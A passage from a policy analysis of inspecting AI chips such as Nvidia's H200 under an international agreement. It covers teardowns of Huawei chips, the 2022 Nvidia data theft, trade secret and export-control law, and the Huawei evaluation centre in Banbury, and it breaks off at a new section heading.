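Most of the published evidence comes from old chips. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 chip-imaging papers that specified the manufacturing generation, and most dealt with chips from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs, the transistors with raised fins that manufacturers adopted around 2012. None covered the newer transistors whose gate surrounds the channel, which are already in production. The H200 uses FinFETs from TSMC's 5 nm family, so it is well ahead of the chips in nearly all the public research.

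The test chips were also tiny. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that pace, a single microscope would take more than three years to cover one layer of an H200, and the H200's smaller features would require finer, slower scans. A laboratory could run many microscopes at once, but it would have to keep the images consistent across them.

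Packages now hold several dies, which makes them difficult to inspect with methods developed for single dies. Xi and colleagues describe how a packaging plant could slip an extra component in among the dies. A laboratory that cleared the processor die would still have to examine everything around it.

Nobody has published a detection rate for implants in a current AI chip, or how many dies a laboratory would use up to measure it. Commercial teardown companies open such chips, but they sell their findings and have little reason to publish how often they misread a circuit.

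## What rivals already learn from teardowns and theft

A rival that can get hold of a chip will learn some of its secrets even without the maker agreeing to an inspection, so an agreed inspection does harm only through anything more that it reveals. Commercial teardowns show how much a laboratory can learn from a chip it has bought. Theft cases show what people have taken from design files and how hard that is to establish.

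### Teardowns of Huawei's chips

TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, takes chips apart and sells the findings to engineers, strategists and competitors. It recently examined the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei designed and the Chinese foundry SMIC manufactured. SMIC had not announced which process it used, and observers disagreed about whether it was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved version of an older 7 nm process. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), measurements showed that it was N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that still falls well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

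TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covers the chip's structures and materials. The company's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the manufacturing process, including the wire spacing at every level and the patterning method for each layer. Only subscribers can see the measurements, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the reconstruction is.

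Ahmad and Wagner (2026) published many of their figures in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has built its own teardown laboratory in Oregon. For comparison, they also opened a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on its N6 process.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
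| Spacing of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest metal wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

Ahmad and Wagner also worked out part of the manufacturing method. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest lines, and its older machines cannot print fins 32 nm apart in one exposure. A foundry can still make such fins by printing lines further apart, coating their sides and then removing the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed, or four if the process is repeated.

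Only the final fins remain in the chip, so Ahmad and Wagner had to work out from them how SMIC had printed the pattern. They inferred that SMIC had printed lines 128 nm apart and split them twice, which gives a regular 32 nm grid across the whole chip. The fins in the processor cores could also have come from an odd printed pattern with alternating gaps of 110 and 120 nm, but the fins in a block of memory followed a different sequence, and the regular grid was a simpler explanation that fitted both.

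The same teardown exposed some of Huawei's design. A photograph of the whole die showed the main blocks and the area of each. Compared with the previous Kirin chip, Huawei had added a mid-sized processor core, raised the number of graphics units from four to six and doubled the fastest core's private memory. Speed tests gave further clues. The smallest cores showed no visible change in architecture, but they did 14 per cent more integer work per clock cycle, so Huawei had probably changed how they worked as well as shrinking them.

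Ahmad and Wagner also used the measurements to estimate what SMIC might build next. They think it could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, though each step would make manufacturing harder. A rival who buys a current chip can therefore make an informed guess about its successor.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is closer to the chips that an AI agreement would cover. TechInsights (2025) had completed its first analyses of the chip by late August that year. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that by October TechInsights had concluded that TSMC made the dies in several samples, and had found an older type of high-bandwidth memory and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. Export controls had ended Huawei's business with TSMC in 2020. The teardowns could identify who made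 the parts, but not who had ordered them or how they reached Huawei.

### What the teardowns could not find

A teardown cannot measure yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because the failed chips never leave the factory. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expected SMIC's N+3 process to have serious yield problems because its wires are so close together. That inference is reasonable, but SMIC knows the actual yield and the settings that improve it.

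Design intent was also mostly guesswork. Ahmad and Wagner could see that Huawei had given the Kirin 9030 a second small AI core, where an earlier flagship chip had a second large one, but they could not see why. They suggest that Huawei had cut the number of AI cores in the intervening chips to save space, though the engineers' reasons are in documents and in people's heads.

Even the measurements were less solid than the table suggests. Ahmad and Wagner took the finest measurements from a handful of cuts and describe the absolute numbers as approximate. They could tell double from quadruple patterning, but would not say which layers of the TSMC chip used EUV. One cut aimed at the graphics logic hit a block of memory instead, and its odd layout puzzled them until a chemical analysis explained it.

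Some indirect evidence suggests that such measurements are not enough to copy a process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Hua Hong could have bought a Huawei phone and examined the chip inside, and it would have much less need of a licence if it could learn everything that way. The licence may also settle who has the right to use the technology.

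The teardowns are weak evidence of a laboratory's ability to find an implant. The features that identify a process repeat all over the chip, so a few cuts are enough to identify it. Several of Ahmad and Wagner's cross-sections were only 562.5 nm wide, about one twenty-thousandth of the width of the Kirin die. But an implant might be in just one place, so a laboratory looking for it has to examine the whole chip.

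This difference affects who would lose most from an agreed inspection. Restricting inspectors to a small area would do little to protect a foundry's process, because nearly any cross-section would reveal the same fins, gates and wires. But a rival can already make that cross-section from a chip it has bought, so the foundry loses little more when inspectors examine a chip that is already on sale. The designer has more to protect, because the details of a design are spread over the whole die.

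### Rivals can get Nvidia's chips

Most of the published detail concerns phone processors. SemiAnalysis releases some teardowns of consumer chips for free and concentrates on data-centre hardware for its major clients, so it is least likely to publish its results on the AI chips that matter most here. Ahmad and Wagner mention that the laboratory has reverse-engineered an optical component belonging to a major TSMC customer, which they do not name. There is no public account of an Nvidia AI chip as detailed as Ahmad and Wagner's account of the Kirin.

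Lack of access to the chips is unlikely to stop a Chinese laboratory from doing a teardown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). A few days earlier, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). A laboratory needs only a few dozen chips, so even a strict export ban would probably not prevent a teardown.

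### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

Thieves can take information that a rival could not recover by examining a chip under a microscope. Baker and colleagues cite two news reports for their claim that much of the leading AI chip technology has already been stolen. It is worth checking how much of that claim the two cases support.

Nvidia discovered a break-in on 23 February 2022, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have copied a terabyte of data, including schematics and firmware, and threatened to publish it in stages unless Nvidia paid. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia confirms data was stolen in hack* reported that Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information". Nvidia did not confirm the rest of the group's claim.

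The first 19 gigabytes that Lapsus$ released contained source code and data about graphics drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip. An anonymous person also sent a website a screenshot of what appeared to be the source code for DLSS, Nvidia's image-sharpening software for games. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* treats the screenshot as unconfirmed and reports that some of the leaked data mentioned Blackwell, a generation Nvidia had not yet announced. All of this was valuable to Nvidia, but driver code is not a chip design, and the name of a future product reveals very little.

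SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* describes a more serious loss. The leak included files for testing and simulating chips, which show how Nvidia models a design before building it and compares architectural choices. This information is close to the design intent that a teardown misses. SemiAnalysis predicted that the files would let Chinese companies catch up massively, and that Western competitors would avoid them because using them would be illegal. That prediction, made while the leak was still going on, is not evidence that anyone built a better chip from the files.

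Lapsus$ said it also held a 250-gigabyte hardware folder with silicon design documents and Verilog, a language in which engineers write RTL. This would be the most damaging item, but these accounts report it only as an allegation, and a gang demanding money has a strong incentive to exaggerate what it holds. If the claim was true, the thieves had the most useful form of the design. It might still be useful, because Nvidia announced the H200's generation the month after the break-in, and much of the RTL must have existed by then.

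The other report that Baker and colleagues cite, from 2024, concerns an engineer accused of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and passing them to start-ups in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted the engineer of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. A court would learn nothing about Nvidia's technology from this case, because it concerns Google's.

In these cases, thieves took some important files from two leading companies. The cases do not show that a rival state holds the RTL of a current Nvidia chip, so they are weak evidence that much of the technology has already leaked. A theft also helps only those who receive the files, so Nvidia could still lose a great deal by showing its RTL to one government even if another had already stolen it.

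### The 2026 espionage allegations

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia chips, had been passing information to Beijing. The executive had developed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Nvidia denied the report, and China's foreign ministry called it baseless.

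None of the published accusations described here identifies a chip design that changed hands. Nvidia said that customers such as Megaspeed received ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets, according to *Chinese woman close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang accused of passing information* (2026). In a written statement to Congress on 1 December, Huang said he did not believe he had ever given the executive sensitive or confidential information, Stanciuc reported.

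Two days later, senators questioned Huang about smuggled chips, sales to Megaspeed and the relationship itself (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those subjects concern access to finished chips much more than access to design files. A chief executive could reveal product plans or prices in conversation, but the RTL of an AI chip is too long to pass on that way. The denials come from people with an interest in making them, so they do not settle whether any information passed. Still, the allegations give no particular reason to think that China now has Nvidia's designs.

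### What the public cases miss

Teardown companies choose which chips to open and which results to publish. SemiAnalysis used its Kirin report to introduce its new laboratory, criticise TechInsights and invite readers to commission work. Such a company will naturally emphasise what it managed to measure. State laboratories have no customers to attract and may publish nothing, even if their equipment is better. Commercial results therefore give a fair estimate of the minimum a determined state could learn from a chip it buys, but are little help in estimating the maximum.

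Theft cases have a different bias. The public usually hears of a theft because the victim noticed it, prosecutors found a suspect, or the thief wanted attention. Lapsus$ wanted attention because its threats depended on publicity. An intelligence service that had copied the same hardware folder would have kept quiet, and Nvidia might never have known. So the public record probably leaves out some of the most serious thefts and includes claims that thieves inflated and losses that companies played down.

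The detailed teardowns cited here are of Huawei's chips, and the theft cases concern American companies. There is much less public evidence of what Chinese laboratories have learned from Nvidia's chips, or of what anyone has stolen from Huawei. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore easily underestimate how much their own side already knows about the other's chips.

This uncertainty makes past theft a poor basis for setting the terms of an inspection. Showing a rival the RTL does the designer little harm if the rival already has it, but otherwise it may be the most damaging disclosure the designer ever makes. The designer cannot tell whether the rival has the code, and the rival will not want to admit to a theft to get easier terms.

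### What each route adds

If a rival can buy the chip, it makes sense to compare an inspection with a teardown in the rival's own laboratory. The middle columns below show what an agreed inspection would add to a teardown, and the last column shows what a successful theft could add.

| Secret | Bought chip | Agreed imaging adds | RTL review adds | Theft could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, suppliers and process dimensions | Most of them, from a few cuts | Very little | Almost nothing | Exact figures from company documents |
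| Size and arrangement of the main blocks | Most of it, with some guesses about function | Little, unless the reference design labels the blocks | The function of each block under review | Labels and plans, including for unreleased chips |
| Layout and netlist | Recoverable in part, with many errors and much labour | Little from the images, but an exact copy if the reference design is the full layout | The logic of the part under review, but not its layout | An exact copy, if the thief reaches the files |
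| RTL and design intent | Guesses from structure and speed tests | Little | Nearly all the code under review, plus the reasons if the designer must justify them | Code, simulations and internal documents |
| Process know-how | Clues about which methods worked | Slight clues from variation between chips | Almost nothing | Written recipes and yields, but little of the staff's experience |

The imaging column depends heavily on how much of the reference design the rival receives. A rival can photograph its own copy of the chip, but it cannot produce an error-free layout file to correct the photographs. A full layout from the designer would provide that file, while stripped-down files like those in Puschner and colleagues' experiment would add far less. The designer should therefore bargain harder over the files than over the photographs.

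Imaging chips under an agreement could still save a rival a lot of work. A state without a strong laboratory could gain much more from a clean set of images than a state that can make its own. This is less of a concern if the laboratory keeps the images and gives the inspecting party only a result.

The comparison is also very different for a chip that its owner uses only in its own data centres or has not yet released. A rival may have no copy to open, so an inspection would also reveal everything in the first column. The foundry has little left to hide on a chip already on sale, but it would have good reason to object to an inspection of one of these chips.

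## What trade secret law and export controls permit

Trade secret law and export controls both limit what an inspector may learn from a chip. Trade secret law protects a company against people who take its information improperly, so the company can allow an inspection by agreeing to it. Export controls let the government forbid a disclosure even if the company consents. Nvidia could therefore break American law by showing its RTL (the code that describes a chip's logic) to Chinese reviewers, even under a sound contract.

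### Taking apart a chip that is on sale

Buyers may generally study the products that companies sell them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets companies sue in US federal courts people who acquire secrets by "improper means". The U.S. Code (2021) defines the term to include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering. According to the law firm Fish & Richardson, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bonito Boats* (1989) that the public may discover secrets by reverse engineering products on the open market.

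The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar rule in its chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*. Anyone may learn a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid duty limits what they may learn from it. The directive harmonises national laws, according to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, so a laboratory should face much the same rule in any member state.

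China's Supreme People's Court adopted a comparable rule in 2020. It allows people to dismantle, measure and analyse a product they obtained through public channels. Someone who first got the secret improperly cannot use later reverse engineering as a defence.

Sellers can try to forbid dissection by contract, and Fish & Richardson mention that the Texas statute protects reverse engineering "unless prohibited". But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a laboratory that buys a chip from a reseller may not be bound by the designer's terms.

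How the laboratory got the chip can also matter. Most American states have adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose official comments treat reverse engineering as proper if the buyer obtained the product "by a fair and honest means", according to Fish & Richardson. That phrase could be read either way for a smuggled chip. Nvidia could argue that smuggling fails the test. The laboratory could reply that export rules protect national security, not Nvidia's secrets, and that it bought the chip from an ordinary dealer, who did the smuggling.

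### Photographing the layout

The U.S. Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 specifically protects chip layouts, which it calls mask works. The U.S. Code gives the owner of a mask work the exclusive right to reproduce it "by optical, electronic, or any other means". A complete set of microscope images could well count as a reproduction, so a laboratory needs an exception to make one.

Section 906, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights*, makes an exception for reproducing a chip layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the techniques in it, or its circuitry, logic flow or arrangement of components. Searching for implants means evaluating the circuitry, so the exception very probably covers it, though this is a reading of the text and not a court ruling.

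The exception also lets competitors who analyze a layout use the results in an original layout made for sale, which inspectors don't need to do. Competitors may not simply copy the old layout, and the line between copying and original design can be hard to draw. In *Brooktree v. AMD*, the chip company AMD pointed to its long record of design work, but a jury still found that it had infringed a competitor's layout, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992.

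Cutting a chip open raises fewer legal problems than photographing it. According to FindLaw's *Limitation on exclusive rights*, the owner of a lawfully made chip may use or dispose of it without the designer's permission, but may not reproduce it.

China's 2001 regulations on chip layouts also allow copying for evaluation, analysis, research and teaching. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement contains a similar exception, so the rule would be much the same in most countries with a chip industry.

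### Reading RTL under a promise of secrecy

A reviewer who reads RTL learns the secret from the designer in return for a promise of secrecy, rather than by working it out from a product. Under the U.S. Code, a person who acquires a secret in circumstances that create a duty of secrecy can be liable for using or disclosing it without consent. So can someone who received it through that person and knew, or had reason to know, where it came from. A Chinese reviewer could therefore search Nvidia's code for implants but could not lawfully pass it to Huawei, and Huawei could not lawfully use it if it knew where the code came from.

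Huawei could not defend itself by saying that it might have learned the same thing from a teardown. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* explains that a prosecution does not fail because someone could have discovered the secret by reverse engineering. The case depends on how the accused actually got it. A rival may use a layout it rebuilt from its own photographs in ways that would be unlawful if it had taken an identical file from an inspection.

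Misuse would be hard to prove. A reviewer cannot forget how an arithmetic unit works, and might later suggest the same idea to a colleague without copying any code. Nvidia would have to show that an improvement in a Chinese chip came from the review and not from a teardown, a published paper or independent work, all of which are lawful. Barring reviewers from designing chips for several years after the review would reduce the risk and leave Nvidia with less to prove.

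If a company breaks its promise, the designer can sue for damages and an injunction. Suing a foreign state is much harder. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act bars most claims against states in American courts, with exceptions for commercial activity and for states that have waived their immunity. The investor Elliott Broidy sued Qatar, accusing it of hacking and stealing trade secrets. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Qatar was immune, partly because covert surveillance by a government is not commercial activity.

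A signed inspection agreement would give the designer a better case than Broidy had, but a court might still regard verifying a treaty as government business. The designer should therefore ask the state for an express waiver of immunity before the review begins. It should also ask the state to deposit money with a third party, because a designer that wins in court may still have trouble collecting the judgment from a state.

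Some remedies can be used against the companies that profit from a leak, though none makes the design secret again. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of products made with misappropriated trade secrets, and in 2011 a federal appeals court confirmed that it can do so even when the misappropriation happened in China. An import ban would have little effect on a Chinese AI chip that nobody intended to sell in the United States. The designer's government could also complain to the World Trade Organization, but China could invoke the exception for essential security interests.

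### When looking at a chip counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control American goods, software and information that have both military and civilian uses. Its restrictions on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them by citing China's goal of overtaking the United States militarily.

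The regulations' term for controlled information is "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces the legal definition, which covers information in any form that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The examples include design files, photographs and "information revealed through visual inspection".

Technology for making chips falls mainly under entry 3E001 of the control list. According to Base, a website that republishes government data, the entry covers technology for developing or producing most of the electronics on the list. Its stated exclusions do not include advanced AI chips. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology* explains that "development" means every stage before mass production, including design, while "production" includes manufacture, inspection and testing. RTL, netlists and layouts are therefore development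 technology, and a foundry's recipes are production technology.

Entry 3E001 may not cover every block on the chip. Controls apply only to technology "required" for a listed item, according to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, and the regulations limit that word to technology peculiarly responsible for the controlled level of performance. AI chips are listed because of their computing speed, which a root of trust does not increase. A designer could therefore argue that 3E001 does not cover the code for its root of trust. The argument is untested, and separate encryption controls might cover the code anyway. If it holds, limiting a review to that code could have a legal advantage as well as a commercial one.

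According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology can be "released" to a foreign person through conversation, documents, or "visual or other inspection" that reveals it. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) specifies that the inspection must actually reveal technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily meet that test, and a theoretical chance to see technology is not a release.

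An inspector does not receive controlled technology just by seeing and counting H200s in a data centre. Microscope images of every layer of the chip could well reveal controlled technology, and a full layout file certainly would.

Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A neutral inspection lab in California could make a deemed export just by employing a Chinese engineer, unless the engineer was a US permanent resident.

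### Published and stolen information

These controls do not cover published information. BIS counts information as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and a paid subscription open to everyone can qualify. BIS said in questions and answers on its 2016 rule that copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. The rules should therefore not cover SemiAnalysis' free report on Huawei's Kirin chip. They might cover a TechInsights report if its subscribers must agree to keep it confidential.

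After BIS proposed this definition in 2015, a commenter pointed out that it did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed in its 2016 final rule and said that other laws deal with such cases. It is therefore unclear whether the Nvidia files that Lapsus$ released in 2022 count as published. Companies that knowingly used them would face trade secret claims either way.

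Selling a chip does not publish its design in this sense, even though any buyer can cut it open. A licence to sell the chip also does not allow the company to disclose its design. The US government eased its licensing of the H200 in January 2026, but that did not permit Nvidia to show Chinese inspectors the chip's RTL.

### Controls on the inspector's tools

A neutral inspection lab outside the United States may need American permission for its own equipment. According to Base, one export control entry covers electron microscopes designed for imaging chips if they can place the sample to within 30 nm and have several other features. Another covers software that turns microscope images into a layout or a netlist, as Base's *ECCN 3D907* describes. A lab looking for implants needs such a microscope, and also needs the software to check the wiring.

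Both entries allow an exception meant mainly for close American allies, so a laboratory in an allied country would be easier to equip than one in a country that China regards as neutral.

A laboratory's ownership could also subject it to export restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies, including its rules on certain foreign-made items, to firms at least half-owned by those companies. BIS says it suspended the extension that November, until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has renewed the suspension, a laboratory half-owned by a blacklisted Chinese company now faces the same restrictions as its owner.

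### Taiwanese and Chinese controls

Even with American permission, inspecting a chip made by TSMC could break Taiwanese law. Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a serious crime to steal certain trade secrets for China or another foreign power, or to disclose them without authority. In 2023 the government published its first list of protected technologies, which includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. The crime requires theft or a lack of authority, so an inspection with TSMC's full consent is probably not an offence under that provision. TSMC might still need a permit to export controlled technology.

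China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and technical data as well as goods. It also applies when a Chinese company or citizen provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so it resembles the American rule on deemed exports. If American reviewers went to Shenzhen to read Huawei's RTL, Huawei would have to check whether the code was on any control list. Even if it wasn't, China's laws on state secrets and data security could stop the review.

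These lists can change quickly. On 9 October 2025 Chinese authorities issued seven announcements that tightened controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The announcements did not cover chip designs, but Beijing could add them in the same way.

### China's sanctions on TechInsights

On the same day, China's Ministry of Commerce put 14 foreign organisations, including TechInsights, on its unreliable entity list. The ministry barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also forbade people and organisations in China to do business or cooperate with them, especially by transferring data and sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025).

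Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that TechInsights had helped expose the workings of Huawei's AI chips and their dependence on foreign parts. Retaliation is therefore a natural explanation for China's blacklisting of the firm. The listing also covers nine TechInsights subsidiaries and has no recorded end date, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025).

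The sanctions did not stop the teardowns. Huawei's Kirin 9030 went on sale in phones after the listing, and TechInsights soon published an analysis of it. TechInsights needs only a chip to do a teardown, and it can get one outside China.

The same sanctions would severely disrupt an agreed inspection, because a laboratory that works with Huawei's consent needs data from Huawei, such as a reference design, and the ban on cooperation would cut off that data. Beijing can therefore do more damage to a laboratory that follows an agreement than to one that buys a phone and cuts it open. An inspection agreement should protect the laboratory from sanctions for doing its job. Otherwise, one side could end the inspections by blacklisting the inspector.

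### Four inspections under current law

The table applies these rules to a Chinese inspecting party and an American chip.

| Inspection | Trade secret and layout law | American export controls |
|---|---|---|
| The rival images a chip it has lawfully bought | Lawful in principle, unless a valid contract forbids it (settled) | No clear ban, but dissection may breach the terms of the chip's licence (inference) |
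| The rival images a restricted chip | Disputed, because someone obtained the chip illegally (inference) | Supplying the chip without a licence is a violation (settled); the status of what the laboratory learns is unclear |
| The rival reads RTL in the United States | Lawful with the owners' consent, and misuse is unlawful (settled) | Reading is a release (settled); the need for a licence depends on the code and the reader (partly inference) |
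| The rival receives only pass or fail | The rival acquires no design secret (strong inference) | Probably no release to the rival, though laboratory staff may receive one (strong inference) |

Export law leaves some doubt about whether a Chinese laboratory needs authorisation to image a lawfully bought H200 in China. BIS requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of technology, even to oneself, and that wording arguably covers delayering a chip. But when BIS explained the requirement in 2016, it said it wanted to make clear who is responsible when someone uses a password or hacks into a database, and it did not mention teardowns.

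The chip's export licence may be the greater obstacle. BIS approves a sale for the end use described in the application, and a different use in the same country can require new authorisation. If a chip was licensed for a data centre, dissolving its package in acid at a laboratory is arguably a different use. BIS could remove this doubt by stating in each licence whether the buyer may dissect a few samples.

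The Blackwell chips found in Shanghai are an example of restricted chips. Anyone who sent them there without a required licence broke American rules, and a laboratory that knowingly worked on them could also be violating those rules. The US government would struggle to enforce them inside China. It could prosecute the smugglers or blacklist the laboratory, but the laboratory would already have its images by then.

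The United States has been lenient when its own side dissects Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American rules, but said it did not intend to act against people who obtained one solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. An agreement could let Chinese laboratories analyze a set number of American chips on the same terms.

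Letting a foreign engineer read RTL for an AI chip in the designer's country is clearly a release, but it may not always need a licence. When the chip controls began in 2022, the main restriction on advanced chips and their technology did not apply to deemed exports, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore have read some of this code without a licence under that restriction. In September 2024 BIS added a limited number of deemed export requirements for chip development and production, and other control list entries cover fast processor cores and encryption. Whether a licence is needed now depends on which entries fit the code, so a company would be reckless to proceed without a ruling from BIS.

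The exemption would cover only reading the design. If the engineer took notes back to Beijing, or sent them there, that would be an ordinary export. BIS has warned American professors to assume that a visiting Chinese expert will "be debriefed later about anything of potential military value". A government reviewer would be debriefed routinely. The safest arrangement is to let reviewers take home their conclusion but no technical details.

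Information can leak from the inspectors too. If American reviewers find a weakness in Huawei's RTL and explain how to repair it, the explanation could itself release American technology to Huawei. Baker and colleagues want the two sides to fix the weaknesses a review finds, so the reviewers would need a licence that covers advice as well as access.

A pass or fail result shows only whether a chip matches its declared design. BIS does not treat information about an item's basic function or purpose as technology, and this result reveals even less, so the state that receives it should need no licence. Under trade secret law, the state has also acquired nothing it could use to build a chip.

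Foreign laboratory staff who view the images to produce the result may themselves receive a release. Encryption partly avoids this problem. BIS does not count unclassified technology as exported when it crosses a border under strong end-to-end encryption, provided that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The exemption excludes data intentionally stored in certain countries, including China, so a laboratory in Geneva could hold encrypted images under this rule more easily than one in Beijing. But a laboratory in either city would need the key to compare the images with a reference design, and having the key would end the exemption unless the laboratory was the intended recipient. An intended recipient would still need whatever licence the release to its own staff required.

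### What would have to change

Trade secret and chip layout law need little change for a voluntary inspection, because the owners can consent and section 906 of the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act already allows the imaging. A treaty could narrow the gap in enforcement by requiring each state to waive its immunity and accept binding arbitration for leaks by its inspectors.

Export controls are the larger obstacle. BIS could license a single review under its existing rules. According to BIS, a licence for a named organisation normally covers its permanent and regular foreign employees, so BIS would not have to license every reviewer separately. But the agency has spent four years trying to keep this technology from China, and it would probably refuse unless the White House had already decided to support the agreement.

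Regular inspections would need a standing exception to export controls, and American regulations already contain one for inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it authorises the release of controlled technology that foreign inspectors pick up by looking at American equipment or talking to staff. It also lets them use abroad what they learned in the United States. The exception applies only if the inspectors strictly protect confidential business information, and it does not let them export samples collected in the United States.

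A chip version would also have to cover microscope images and design files. The ban on exporting samples would force the laboratory to work inside the United States or obtain its chips elsewhere. The exception for international nuclear inspectors is a worse model, because it covers equipment and software but not technology.

An American exception would bind only the United States. BIS notes that complying with its rules does not excuse anyone from foreign law, so Taiwan and China would need to make their own exceptions. Most states do not recognise Taiwan, and Beijing would object to its joining a treaty as an equal party, so the negotiators would probably need a separate undertaking from Taipei, or from TSMC with Taipei's approval.

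Congress would probably have to act if the agreement forced companies to open their designs. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation when it takes them. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company sue the government if an inspection leaks its secrets, and directs the government to seek the money from those responsible. A similar law for chips would spare Nvidia from having to sue China, though a court would still have to decide how much the leaked design was worth.

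## How independent labs have reviewed secret designs

Even when the law allows a company to open its design, someone must still decide who will inspect it. Companies have let outsiders examine closely guarded products for years, though these have mostly been software, network equipment and smart card chips. The fullest public record comes from Banbury, England, where British reviewers read Huawei's source code.

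### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies had built Huawei equipment into their networks, and the government wanted someone to search it for weaknesses. The centre's staff read the code, tested the equipment and reported their findings to the phone companies, to Huawei's engineers and to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the government's role.

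Huawei employed the reviewers at its UK evaluation centre. Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre with Huawei's money, and was alarmed in 2013 to learn otherwise. The committee called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ employees to staff it, according to the reply from the UK Government (2013).

The UK's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Review by the National Security Adviser* (2013) explains why the government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. Huawei employees could get complete access to the company's code, products and engineers. Non-disclosure agreements that Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers would have restricted outsiders' access. And if GCHQ had put itself between Huawei and its customers, the taxpayer might have become liable for commercial losses.

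Chip designers also depend on suppliers, since they license blocks from other companies. A reviewer paid by the designer might be covered by those existing licences.

The British side controlled who could work at the centre. After 2013 GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and nearly every reviewer needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically for six months, and the centre removed one who failed, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Both sides also had to approve the building. British security teams assessed it, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

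From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it in its later years, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government departments and phone companies. The board worked by consensus, but if the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) forbid anyone who receives confidential information through the board from passing it on without the owner's written consent. Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or choice of work.

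### What the reviewers found

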